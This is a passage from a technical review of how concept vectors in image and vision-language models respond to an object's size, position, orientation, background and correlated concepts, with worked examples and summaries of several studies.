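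COCO does not record how far away people are, so Schwalbe estimated how tall each person would appear if standing upright, using the distances between joints and standard body proportions. An arm that points at the camera looks shorter than it is, so when different joints gave different heights, Schwalbe took the largest. This worked for about 46% of the people. People counted as "far" if their estimated height was 0.2 to 0.38 times the height of the picture, "middle" if it was 0.38 to 0.71 times, and "close" if it was 0.71 to 1.33 times. The "close" category includes people who don't fit in the frame. Every category had more than 10,000 training examples for each body part.

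Schwalbe fitted the concept vectors with a modified version of Net2Vec. With the original settings, the average IoU for object parts was below 0.05, which is no better than marking the whole picture as the concept. Schwalbe got much better masks by changing several training settings together, including the optimisation algorithm, the learning rate and the measure of error.

Schwalbe first fitted vectors to people of all sizes and tested them on each size separately. IoU differed between sizes, but by no more than Schwalbe expected from the way IoU treats small objects, so this test showed no sign of bias.

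Next, Schwalbe fitted vectors to one size only. If the network represented near and distant legs separately, a vector fitted only to distant legs should do better on them than a vector fitted to all legs. But fitting to a single size sometimes made the results worse, even for that size. Schwalbe concluded that the network uses at least partly the same representation for all sizes.

The directions of the vectors also suggest that the network shares one representation across sizes, though they are weaker evidence than the test results. In the layers with the best results, each single-size vector had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the all-size vector. This is a strong resemblance, since two random directions in a layer with 512 channels usually have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and two vectors that are each 45 degrees from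 a third can be perpendicular to each other, so these cosines don't establish how similar the near and far vectors are.

The "far" vector differed most from the all-size vector. This is a little surprising, because the collection had many more far people than close ones, which should have pulled the all-size vector towards "far". The network may represent distant body parts somewhat differently, or the "far" vector may be less precise because its masks are tiny.

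Schwalbe also tried to rebuild the all-size vector as a weighted sum of the single-size vectors, but the best attempts reached a cosine similarity of at most 0.95. Schwalbe attributes this to information lost when training on one size at a time. Another possibility is that the full collection also contained people outside the three categories, including those whose size Schwalbe could not estimate.

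Schwalbe judged the representation of body parts to be mostly independent of size. This is evidence about the networks themselves, because a single direction could hardly mark legs of all sizes if the network had no common representation of them. The finding covers only people who take up at least a fifth of the picture's height.

### How mask resolution favours large objects

Schwalbe's conclusion depends on how much IoU should fall for small objects even when the vector works equally well for them. Schwalbe does not calculate this, but a simple example shows that the effect can be large. In VGG16's last group of filtering layers, each cell of the 14 by 14 grid corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of the picture, so a mask predicted on this grid has imprecise edges when enlarged to the picture's size. Suppose a vector finds every object, but the predicted mask always extends 4 pixels too far on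 each side. For square objects, the IoU would be:

| Width of the object | Pixels in the true mask | Pixels in the predicted mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 4,096 | 5,184 | 0.79 |
| 16 pixels | 256 | 576 | 0.44 |
| 8 pixels | 64 | 256 | 0.25 |

The vector detects all three objects, but the smallest scores less than a third as much as the largest. Many of Schwalbe's targets were smaller still. The width of a dot on a hand was 0.025 times the person's height. In VGG16's 224 by 224 pixel images, the dot would be less than 6 pixels wide for a person as tall as the image and less than 2 for a person a third as tall. Schwalbe suggests that low resolution and imprecise masks may be why the two smaller networks did badly on hands and feet. An effect this large could hide a modest bias against distant people.

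In a test set of mixed sizes, this comes on top of the pooled IoU's tendency to hide missed small objects.

Resolution can also affect the vector itself. During fitting, the method compares a predicted mask on a coarse grid with a true mask at full resolution. One way to do this is to shrink the true mask to the grid. An 8-pixel wheel then covers at most a quarter of a cell. If a cell counts as "wheel" only when the wheel covers more than half of it, the wheel disappears from the mask, and the fit treats its activations as "not wheel". This pushes the vector away from small wheels. Motzkus and colleagues attributed Net2Vec's preference for large wheels to coarse masks, and this is one way that preference could arise.

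Schwalbe did the opposite and enlarged the prediction to the size of the true mask, so small body parts stayed in the labels. The measure of error helped too. For a true mask $M$ and a predicted mask $P$, it was

$$\text{Dice loss} = 1 - \frac{2\sum M \cdot P}{\sum M + \sum P} ,$$

where the sums run over the pixels of one picture. If the prediction misses the concept completely, the loss is 1, whether the concept has 30 pixels or 3,000. Under a measure that adds up errors pixel by pixel, missing the larger one would cost a hundred times as much. So Schwalbe's version of Net2Vec gave small objects more weight, which may be part of the reason why it showed no clear preference for large ones.

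### Correct masks and shares of attribution

Schwalbe's result and the wheel finding can also both be true because the two studies measured different things. Schwalbe checked whether a vector marks the right pixels. Motzkus and colleagues sorted their photographs by concept usage, which can be low even for a wheel that the vector marks perfectly.

How a part's size affects usage depends on what else changes. If a bicycle moves further away, its wheels and frame shrink together, so the wheels' share of the detector's evidence should stay about the same, and so should the usage of an ideal wheel vector. Schwalbe's size categories reflect distance in this sense, because a leg shrinks along with the rest of the person. The small wheels that Motzkus and colleagues mention, on planes and office chairs, are small parts of larger objects, so they may supply a smaller share of the evidence. Measuring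 usage for one bicycle at several distances would separate the effect of size from the effect of this share. If usage fell with distance, the vector itself would be a more likely cause than the wheels' share of the evidence.

Schwalbe also tested only Net2Vec-type vectors, so the result may not hold for the CAVs and Pattern-CAVs in the wheel study, which were computed from averaged activations.

A vector can be insensitive to size even in a layer that contains plenty of information about size. Suppose the activations for a wheel of size $s$ are $a = c + s\,w$, where $c$ is the same for all wheels and $w$ is the direction in which activations change as a wheel grows. A vector $v$ gives the score

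$$v \cdot a = v \cdot c + s\,(v \cdot w) .$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, the last term is zero and the score is the same for every wheel. A different vector, along $w$, could still measure the size.

In *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021) looked for a size direction in two image classifiers, InceptionV3 and ResNet50. They used photographs that each showed a single albatross, kite (the bird) or racing car, and defined size as the share of the picture covered by the object's bounding box. In each layer, they fitted a vector that predicts this share from the averaged activations. The predictions were best in the middle layers and much worse close to the output. The size direction may partly measure the amount of background, since a picture with a smaller albatross usually shows more sky.

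This matters when choosing the layer and the example images. If most of the wheels in the examples are close-ups, the difference between the averages with and without wheels will include part of $w$, and the resulting vector will respond more strongly to large wheels. This risk should be greatest in the middle layers, where Graziani and colleagues found the most information about size.

### Pedestrians from 5 to 50 metres

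*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) studied much smaller objects. A vision-language model answers questions about pictures: its vision encoder turns the picture into activations, and a language model uses these to produce the answer. The study used five models, one of them in two versions. All have fewer than four billion parameters, because the computers in cars cannot run much larger models.

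For each model, the researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that detect a concept from a layer's activations. A probe's weights form a vector, like a CAV. The pictures came from CARLA, a driving simulator, where the researchers rendered the same street with and without a pedestrian, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the kind of street where pedestrians usually appear. They placed the pedestrian 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres away, trained separate probes for each distance, and tested them on a virtual town not used for training.

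At 5 to 20 metres, the probes were close to perfect from the middle layers of the vision encoder onwards. They did worse at 30 to 50 metres. Results for a traffic barrel were similar but declined more at long distances, perhaps because barrels are smaller or appeared less often in the models' training data.

These distances go well beyond Schwalbe's range. At 30 metres, the pedestrian's bounding box is 92 pixels high in a 1,080-pixel-high image, or about 9% of the height. Schwalbe's smallest people took up at least 20% of the height, which by proportion corresponds to a pedestrian roughly 13 metres away. The two studies used very different networks, but their results don't conflict, because the probes also worked well within Schwalbe's range.

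Each distance had its own probes, so the decline at long distances can't come from example images dominated by nearby pedestrians. This leaves the network and the fitting method as possible causes. Like Motzkus and colleagues, Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the encoder's activations over the whole image. At 30 metres, the pedestrian's box covers only 0.2% of the image, so even a clear local signal barely changes the average.

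There is some evidence that the averaging is partly responsible. In the middle layers of the language model, the probes for distant pedestrians improved again. For one model, Ovis2.5, accuracy at 50 metres (corrected for guessing) rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained information about the pedestrian that a linear probe on the average could not detect. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the probes improve because the language model also receives the question, which indicates what to look for. Accuracy was still lower at long distances than at short ones.

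The researchers tested the 5-metre probes on nuScenes, a collection of real traffic scenes, using pedestrians about 5 metres away, to check whether the probes had only learned to recognise CARLA's pedestrians. The probes classified 82 to 98% of 168 pictures correctly, depending on the model. The probes had never been trained on real photographs, so these vectors are not tied to one narrow kind of image. The researchers also added the vectors to the models' activations, or subtracted them, while the models described a picture. In at least 94% of the usable cases, they could remove a pedestrian from the description without making the rest inaccurate. The models therefore use the direction of these vectors, at least for pedestrians at close range.

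The study does not test whether one vector works across distances, because the researchers trained and tested each probe at a single distance. Testing the 5-metre probe on pedestrians at 20 metres would be more informative. The model still represents pedestrians well at 20 metres, so if the 5-metre probe failed there, the vector would be narrow.

### Position in the picture

Whether a vector can depend on position is largely a matter of how many weights it has. Let $a_{hw}$ be the channel values in row $h$ and column $w$ of the grid. A CAV fitted to flattened activations has separate weights $v_{hw}$ for every position, whereas one fitted to averaged activations uses the same $v$ everywhere:

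$$\text{flattened: } \sum_{h,w} v_{hw} \cdot a_{hw} \qquad\qquad \text{averaged: } \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} v \cdot a_{hw} .$$

If a wheel moves across the picture, its activations move to other cells. In the averaged version, this only changes the order in which the terms are added, so the score stays the same. In the flattened version, the wheel's activations are multiplied by different weights, so the score can change. In real networks, even the averaged score can change, because the activations themselves can change when an object moves, for example near the edge of the picture.

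Nicolson and colleagues tested flattened CAVs. It is hard to control where a concept appears in ordinary photographs, so they built a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each picture in the standard version contains four objects. Each object is a square, circle, triangle, plus or cross in one of six colours, and is plain, spotted or striped. A program draws the pictures, so the researchers can, for example, put all the striped objects in a set of examples on the left. They can also choose which combinations a network has to recognise, so they know which concepts it needs.

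To show where a CAV has its weights, they calculated the length of the weight vector at each position,

$$S_{hw} = \|v_{hw}\| .$$

When the striped or red objects in the examples could be anywhere, these lengths, averaged over many CAVs, were about equal across the grid. When the objects were always on the left, almost all of the CAV's weight was on the left. The researchers also greyed out either the middle or the edges of real striped photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers, and the CAVs again followed the position of the stripes. The network stayed the same throughout, so the example images caused the difference.

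In the unrestricted case, the spread is even only when averaged over many CAVs. For "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet, individual CAVs had uneven patterns that changed when the researchers chose a different set of random pictures as negative examples. A user who fits a single CAV may therefore get one that happens to give more weight to certain positions, even if the positive examples are well balanced. Fitting several with different negative examples and averaging them is a simple precaution.

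Position-dependent vectors can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and measured how often moving the activations along a CAV raised the score for that class. CAVs for stripes or triangles on the left usually raised it, while CAVs for the same concepts on the right often did no better than CAVs fitted to random pictures. The CAVs therefore captured a real difference in how this network treated the two sides. The network had to distinguish left from right to do its task, so the result doesn't show that networks in general treat them differently. Preliminary results for a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, also varied with position, though much less.

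Position probably doesn't explain the wheel finding, because Motzkus and colleagues used vectors with one weight per channel, which cannot weight the left and right of the grid differently. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise report that averaging over positions makes CAVs more robust to transformations such as mirroring the picture.

### Orientation as a concept

The wheel finding is about whether an object's vector still works when the object turns. Theodoridis and colleagues made orientation itself the concept and trained probes to tell whether a pedestrian or a bicycle was heading left or right. These are the ranges across the six models at 5 metres, where guessing would give 50% in every row.

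| What the probe or model has to tell | Probe, end of vision encoder | Probe, end of language model | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a pedestrian | 93–100% | 95–100% | 87–100% |
| Which way the pedestrian is walking | 56–71% | 61–67% | 45–53% |
| Which way the bicycle is moving | 70–86% | 75–87% | 38–50% |

The probes were poor at detecting which way a pedestrian was walking and better for bicycles, which are larger. The vectors for the two tasks had a low cosine similarity, at most 0.20, so the models seem to have no general vector for "facing left".

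Averaging is again part of the reason. When the researchers averaged the activations from the left and right parts of the picture separately and gave the probe both averages, it did better at close range, most clearly for bicycles. Some of the encoder's information about orientation is therefore in how activations are arranged across the picture, and a single average removes it. At 20 metres and beyond, even the separate averages were almost useless for the bicycle.

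The poor performance of orientation probes on pedestrians suggests, if anything, that a vector for "pedestrian" still works when the pedestrian turns. The vector gives a linear score to the same averaged activations, so an orientation probe could have used the same direction. If no probe can reliably separate pedestrians walking left from those walking right, the pedestrian vector can't reliably score one group above the other either. The probes did better on bicycles, so a bicycle vector might give higher scores to bicycles facing one way.

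This reasoning covers only a change from left to right, which mirrors a silhouette but otherwise changes it little. A wheel seen from the side is a circle, but edge-on it is a narrow upright bar. A vector could easily respond the same way to mirror images and still fail to detect wheels seen edge-on.

### How a network can join different views

Parts of an image network often respond to only one orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined single channels of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, and found a family in an early layer that responds to curves. As they rotated a picture, the channel that had responded to it gradually became inactive and the channel for the next orientation became active. Together the channels cover all orientations. The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* adds that brightness, texture and colour do not affect the channels' responses.

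Later layers can combine such channels. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored sets of dog-head channels through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each set suppresses the other. Later channels respond to a head facing either way. They call this pattern "unioning over cases", and it surprised them because the network could have used a cruder solution that detects eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

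This has a consequence for concept vectors that one can work out in a simple case. Take a layer before the two sets join, with one channel for each direction. A head facing left gives the activations $(1, 0)$, a head facing right gives $(0, 1)$, and a picture without a dog gives $(0, 0)$. Suppose nine in ten of the example heads face left. The Pattern-CAV, as the difference of the means, is

$$v = 0.9\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1) = (0.9,\ 0.1) .$$

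The vector gives a dog's head facing left a score of 0.9 and one facing right only 0.1. A little noise could lower the second score to that of a picture without a dog. In a layer after the join, a single channel is 1 for both kinds of head, so the imbalance in the examples makes no difference.

The fitting method also matters. A support vector machine that must classify every example correctly gives the vector $(2, 2)$ in the earlier layer. This vector treats both kinds of head alike because the classifier must get the rare heads right too, however few there are. In practice, these classifiers tolerate some errors, and errors on the rare heads add the least to the total penalty.

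So a vector can be narrow in one layer and general in a later one, even with the same network and example images. If this explains why the wheel vector prefers one orientation, the preference should weaken when vectors are fitted in later layers, or in the same layer with a balanced set of examples. Motzkus and colleagues show their sorted wheels for only one layer, so we can't test this with their pictures.

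Something similar may happen for size. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied a small image classifier made of blocks that each add their input to the result they compute. In some channels, the input responded to a small version of a pattern and the block's result to a larger version, so their sum responded to both. In two of the blocks, about 18% of the channels met Longon's criteria for this. Disabling these channels reduced accuracy on enlarged photographs more than disabling other channels did, even after accounting for the difference on photographs of normal size. The effect was small, and Longon identified the channels with artificially generated images, so the evidence is tentative.

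### Tests with rotated objects

An obvious test of orientation would be to photograph one object from many angles against a plain background and measure how the concept vector's score changes. No one seems to have done this for concept vectors. Olah and colleagues propose a similar test for a single channel, using a 3D model of a dog's head rendered from different angles.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) is the closest study, and it examines how well vision-language models judge rotation. The researchers trained linear probes on 972 pairs of photographs from ALOI, a collection that shows objects from different angles. The probes learned to classify how the rotation between the two photographs compared with a threshold, such as 90 degrees, and no object appeared in both the training and validation pairs. On a separate set of test pictures, the probes scored well above chance in every layer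 of the vision encoder. At the point where the model produces its answer, they outperformed the model's own answers in all three models.

A linear probe can therefore recover information about rotation, at least when it can compare two views. As with size, an object's concept vector may be perpendicular to the directions in which activations change as the object turns, so that its score stays the same, or it may partly lie along them. To find out, one could use a collection like ALOI to fit a vector for a type of object to photographs from some angles, test it on the remaining angles, and record where its score drops to that of other objects. Repeating this with examples from all angles would show whether any drop comes from the choice of example images or persists when they are balanced.

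## Does an object's background become part of its concept vector?

Motzkus and colleagues thought that wheels with similar concept usage also appeared in similar contexts. Context is easier to test than orientation, because an experimenter can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. Schwalbe and colleagues did this in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. Their data support the general finding that Net2Vec vectors often capture background. The data give weaker support to their warning that this could hide a network's problems with animals on roads.

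### How background gets past the masks

Masks discourage a Net2Vec vector from relying on background, but the fit only has to reject the backgrounds that occur in the example images.

Suppose all the example cows stand on grass. The layer has one channel that is active on cowhide and another that is active on anything except vegetation. A patch of cow gives the activations $(1, 1)$ and a patch of grass gives $(0, 0)$. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ both score cow 1 and grass 0, but a fit that favours small weights will choose $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. On a road, asphalt gives $(0, 1)$, which $(1, 0)$ scores 0 but $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ scores 0.5, halfway between grass and cow. A few example cows on roads would prevent this, because the fit would then have to give asphalt a low score.

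The background can also change the activations at the object's positions, because each activation depends partly on the surrounding area and, in a transformer, possibly on the whole image.

### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Schwalbe and colleagues took their objects from two image collections with masks. Pascal VOC supplied 20 concepts, such as "car" and "sheep", and ImageNetS50 supplied 50, such as "red fox" and "grand piano". The seven networks were three convolutional classifiers, two transformer classifiers and two object detectors. For each network, the researchers fitted Net2Vec vectors and computed a second kind of global vector by averaging local concept vectors, each fitted to a single image.

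They made new backgrounds in three ways:

- The simplest was to paste the object onto a photograph from Places205, a large collection of scenes.
- For a patchwork, they divided the picture into eight irregular cells and filled each with a piece of a scene.
- For artificial backgrounds, an image generator produced jungles, deserts, volcanic landscapes, abstract patterns and the like.

If a scene already contained a car, the vector for "car" could correctly mark it, but this would count as an error because the mask doesn't include that car. The researchers therefore ran an image classifier on the scenes and removed any with the concept among its top five predictions.

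To look for bias, they took vectors fitted to ordinary photographs and tested them on objects pasted onto ten groups of scenes. They compared the IoU for each group $b$ with the IoU on a random mix of scenes:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{\text{IoU}_b - \text{IoU}_{\text{mix}}}{\text{IoU}_{\text{mix}}} .$$

These changes are relative, so a 27.5% loss would lower a vector's IoU from 0.45 to 0.33. The average for Net2Vec in late layers was about 0.45. The results below are for Net2Vec vectors, averaged over the late layers of all seven networks. The last column shows results for the original photographs.

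| Concept | Engine rooms | Indoors | Roads | Fields | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −27.5% | −17.8% | −6.8% | +10.9% | −6.2% |
| Train | −32.5% | −22.8% | −4.9% | +14.8% | +12.2% |
| Cow | −17.9% | −19.1% | +0.2% | +8.8% | +14.7% |
| Horse | −15.1% | −12.5% | −0.1% | +8.0% | +7.9% |
| Sheep | −10.4% | −7.4% | +1.2% | +7.0% | +17.5% |
| Red fox | −15.4% | −10.0% | −0.9% | +3.5% | +8.1% |
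| Cat | −0.3% | +8.4% | +2.1% | −1.9% | +10.6% |
| TV monitor | 0.0% | +5.4% | −1.2% | +3.1% | +4.5% |

The background clearly affects how well these vectors mark an object, but it is less clear that the vectors have learned to associate the object with its usual surroundings.

### Clutter or context?

Engine-room backgrounds, which the study labels "machinery", lowered the IoU for 19 of the 20 Pascal VOC concepts and 48 of the 50 ImageNetS50 concepts. Field backgrounds raised it for 18 of the 20 Pascal VOC concepts. If the vectors had mainly learned typical surroundings, the best background should vary by concept, and boats should do best on water. But the IoU for boats rose 14.0% on water and 18.0% on fields. Even grand pianos gained 6.4% on fields.

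A simpler explanation is that engine rooms are full of pipes, edges and dark shapes that resemble parts of many objects, whereas a field is mostly uniform. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that rich texture makes engine rooms difficult. Suppose an object has 400 pixels, and the vector correctly marks 360 of them. On a field, it also wrongly marks 40 background pixels, so the IoU is 360/440, or 0.82. In an engine room, it marks the same 360 object pixels but wrongly marks 200 background pixels, so the IoU is 360/600, or 0.60. This 27% drop is about the same as the car's, even though the vector responds to the object exactly as before.

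The average Pascal VOC concept lost 18% in engine rooms and gained 7% on fields, each about two-thirds of the car's change. Across the 20 concepts, those that lost most in engine rooms also tended to gain most on fields (correlation −0.90). Part of this correlation arises because both changes are measured from the same baseline, but it suggests that the concepts differ mainly in how sensitive they are to clutter.

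The researchers interpret the results for animals differently. Since animals should blend into vegetation, they find it counterintuitive that a fox is easier to mark on a field than on a road. They suspect that the vector uses the field as extra evidence for the fox. They call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. But cows, horses and sheep gained 7 to 9% on fields, close to the average for all concepts, including aeroplanes and bottles, so their gain needs no special explanation.

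The result for cars doesn't fit the context explanation either. Cars usually appear on roads, yet the "car" vector did worse on roads than on the random mix, and the "street sign" vector lost 9.7%. Road scenes may contain real cars and signs that the filter missed, although the researchers doubt that this explains the whole drop. Similar errors probably affect the vector for potted plants, which lost 16.5% in gardens.

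The best evidence that context matters comes from indoor scenes. Most concepts did worse there, but cats, TV monitors, sofas and potted plants, which are all common indoors, did better. Clutter alone can't explain why the same rooms would improve results for cats and worsen them for cows. The difference would make sense if the "cat" vector had learned to reject sofas and carpets because they were in its example photographs. But dining tables, which are also common indoors, lost 5.3% there.

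### Animals on roads

Schwalbe and colleagues describe the drop on roads as alarming and mention animals such as the red fox. But in their results, the Net2Vec vectors for cow, horse, sheep and red fox change by about 1% or less on roads. With the averaged local vectors, sheep and foxes lose slightly more than 2%, and cows and horses gain slightly. These differences are small for tests with 10 or 20 original photographs per concept, and the tables give no margins of error. The larger losses on roads are for objects such as boats, bottles and park benches.

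The choice of baseline matters because the random mix is already an unfamiliar setting for a cow. IoU is lower on roads than in the original photographs, by about 13% for cows, 14% for sheep, 8% for foxes and 7% for horses. Testing these vectors only on ordinary photographs would therefore overestimate how well they mark an animal on a road. It would overestimate how well they mark one in the random mix by about as much, so the problem is not specific to roads.

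Some of this loss may come from the pasting. A pasted cow has no shadow, may not match the scene's lighting, and may appear to float above the ground. The original photographs also differ in how cluttered they are, which may be why bottles and chairs did 17 to 18% worse in them than on the random mix.

How much a vector depends on the original background is also partly a result of how it was fitted. With Net2Vec, results for bottles were 18.1% worse in their original photographs than on the random mix. With averaged local vectors, and the same networks and photographs, they were 23.8% better. Results for bicycles and cars also changed from worse to better.

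A poor concept mask also doesn't mean that the network fails to detect the animal. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases they found could be used to construct cases where a network fails.

### Fitting vectors to random backgrounds

Testing a vector on new backgrounds reveals a problem but not its cause. To look for the cause, the researchers fitted new vectors to examples with random backgrounds. If the original example images caused the problem, the new vectors should do better. If some backgrounds remained difficult, the network's own representation might be biased.

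The new vectors did better on objects with new backgrounds. They lost little or nothing on ordinary photographs, so they clearly outperformed the ordinary vectors on a mixture of the two. They did so in early, middle and late layers, most clearly in the early ones. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per example image brought no further gain over using one. The patchwork backgrounds, which put several scenes into each picture, had no clear advantage over simple pasting.

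The network and the fitting method stayed the same, so at least part of the problem came from the example images. The network already contained the information for a vector that works on more backgrounds, but fitting on the ordinary examples had not found it. This is the study's strongest result, and it holds whether the earlier losses came from clutter or context, because fitting on more varied backgrounds produces a vector that excludes pipes as well as asphalt.

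Some of the concepts that improved most had shown little difficulty with particular backgrounds. "Dining table", for example, changed by at most 5.3% on any group of scenes with Net2Vec on Pascal VOC. The first test compares backgrounds with one another, so it can't detect a vector that does equally badly on all new backgrounds. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore recommend fitting vectors to random backgrounds as well as testing on them.

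They also compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity. Vectors fitted to ordinary backgrounds differed considerably from those fitted to random ones. This difference cannot be taken as the amount of background in the ordinary vector, because vectors fitted to the three kinds of random background also differed considerably from one another. Those fitted to pasted scenes and to patchworks were only slightly more alike, although both used scenes from Places205. If randomisation simply removed the background and left the pure concept, all three should have been close together.

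One likely reason is that a classifier's weights also depend on the distractors it has to suppress, such as the sun's glare in the earlier example of a tilted vector. Different backgrounds contain different distractors, so the weights can change even if the part that responds to the object stays the same. Chance probably contributes too, since each concept has only 10 to 50 original photographs. Comparing two vectors fitted to different sets of ordinary photographs would show how much they vary when the type of background stays the same.

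Any difficulty that remains after refitting is harder to explain. It could come from the network, as with the detector that used surfboards and skis as evidence for people. Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, found that image classifiers often lose a good deal of accuracy when objects appear on new backgrounds. Even the most robust one they tested, ConvNeXt-L, lost up to 6.4% on real backgrounds. But even an unbiased network would have difficulty with an engine room, because the pipes there resemble so many other things. To show that the network links cows to fields, one would have to find that cows do worse away from fields than other objects that are equally sensitive to clutter.

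The method would also have to change to settle the question about wheels, because Schwalbe and colleagues tested whole objects. A bicycle pasted onto a beach still has a frame, a chain and pedals next to its wheels, so a wheel vector that relied on bicycle frames would pass the test. To test a part of an object, the experimenter would have to cut out that part and paste it onto other objects as well as into other scenes.

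### Why correlated concepts help a classifier

An object's surroundings often include other concepts, and a classifier can gain from using them. For example, suppose a layer has one channel for triangles and one for red. Each channel is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the example images, all triangles are red and nothing else is.

A classifier that uses only the triangle channel, with a threshold of 0.5, is right 84% of the time. If it adds the two channels and uses a threshold of 1, the gap between the two groups doubles, while the noise grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ because the errors in the two channels partly cancel. Accuracy rises to 92%, so the best weights are $(1, 1)$. These weights are a disadvantage only for shapes that have one property without the other. Blue triangles and red squares both have an average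 score of 1, exactly at the threshold, so the classifier misses half of the blue triangles and mistakes half of the red squares for triangles.

The Pattern-CAV has the same problem. Suppose 90% of the triangles are red, and so are 10% of the other shapes. The difference of the means is then

$$v_{\text{pat}} = (1,\ 0.9 - 0.1) = (1,\ 0.8) .$$

Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, gives weights in the proportion $(1,\ 0.59)$. It relies less on red than the Pattern-CAV does because it accounts for colour varying within each group. The Pattern-CAV was better at ignoring the glare, but it is worse here because red, unlike the glare, is more common with the concept than without it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise notes that if the labels of unwanted features in training data correlate with those of the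 concepts that matter, the Pattern-CAV points towards a mixture of the two.

In an extreme case, the vector may not represent the concept at all. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) tested probes on activations that didn't contain the concept. When the concept was not correlated with another feature, the probe was right about half the time, as expected by chance. Its accuracy rose with the correlation because it was detecting the other feature. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues have since deliberately trained probes to detect a correlated feature instead of the concept.

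### Red triangles, hedges and neckties

Nicolson and colleagues tested correlated concepts with Elements, their collection of computer-drawn shapes. They trained three networks, each on a different version of the collection. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The researchers then fitted CAVs for each network and compared them by cosine similarity.

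The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the first network, slightly similar in the second, and almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept in the third. Consistent with this, the "triangle" CAV scored pictures of red objects about the same as random pictures in the first network, but higher than random pictures in the other two. CAVs for mutually exclusive properties often had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

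These vectors can mislead anyone who uses them to explain a network. In the second network, the class "striped triangles" appeared to be sensitive to red, although colour is not part of its definition. Nicolson and colleagues think this network probably doesn't use red, because it recognised every picture with striped triangles in the test set. This shows that the network doesn't need red, but it may still use it, because every red object in its training data was a triangle, which made red useful evidence.

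The experiment can't show whether the network or the example images made the CAVs similar, because the training data and the example images had the same correlation between color and shape. Training a network only on red triangles doesn't push it to represent the two properties separately. One could test this by fitting new CAVs for the third network with images of blue triangles and red squares. If the new vectors were less similar, the network already represented color and shape separately.

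The example images seem to matter more in one case with real photographs. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Hedges look nothing like sidewalks, but Nicolson and colleagues point out that many of the hedges in their example images stood next to a path or road.

Shared negative examples can have a similar effect. In their skin-cancer application, Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often the most similar pairs. Both opposites had the same negative examples, which were pictures without the structure. This pattern disappeared when the negatives were random pictures. The Pattern-CAV formula shows how this can happen. It subtracts the mean of the negative examples, so two vectors with the same negatives share that term.

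If correlated examples cause the overlap, a different fitting method may be able to reduce it. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together there, because both are common in pictures of men, and their Pattern-CAVs were similar. The researchers fitted all the vectors jointly and added a penalty for any pair that was not perpendicular:

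$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \bigl\| C C^{\top} - I \bigr\|_F^2 .$$

The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, so $CC^{\top}$ contains their pairwise similarities. The penalty is zero when each vector has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with all the others, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight. With a suitable $\alpha$, the vectors became almost perpendicular and on average separated pictures with and without their concepts nearly as well as before. Some vectors improved, such as the one for "pale skin", while others got worse, most of all the one for "young".

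To see what the vectors represented, Erogullari and colleagues added the "necktie" vector to the activations of an image generator. Both the ordinary vector and the new one added a necktie, but the ordinary one also added a moustache and glasses, while the new one changed the rest of the face much less. In a second test, they put timestamps on many of the pictures of blond people so that a network would learn to use the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. White boxes often appeared together with the timestamps. Removing this shortcut with the ordinary timestamp vector sharply reduced the network's accuracy on clean pictures. With the new vector, the network did well on both clean and timestamped pictures.

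Both kinds of vector came from the same network and example images, so the network did not make the overlap unavoidable. But the method can only separate labelled concepts, so keeping roads out of a vector for "wheel" would require labels for roads. It can also remove overlap that should be there, such as the overlap between the vectors for "wheel" and "bicycle".

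## Does one vector average over several kinds of the same thing?

Random backgrounds can keep a vector from depending on an object's surroundings, but the object itself also varies. If a layer represents side-on and front-on wheels differently, a single vector for "wheel" has to represent both. Whether one vector can do this depends on where the two groups of activations lie and on the mix of example images.

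### Two views in two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels. Side-on wheels give the activations $(4, 1)$, front-on wheels $(1, 3)$ and the background $(0, 0)$. If 80% of the example wheels are side-on, the difference of the means is

$$v = 0.8\,(4, 1) + 0.2\,(1, 3) - (0, 0) = (3.4,\ 1.4) .$$

We also need a threshold to decide what counts as a wheel. A natural choice is the midpoint between the average score for wheels and the average score for the background.

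| Front-on wheels among the examples | Vector | Score, side-on | Score, front-on | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | (3.4, 1.4) | 15.0 | 7.6 | 6.76 |
| 5% | (3.85, 1.1) | 16.5 | 7.15 | 8.02 |

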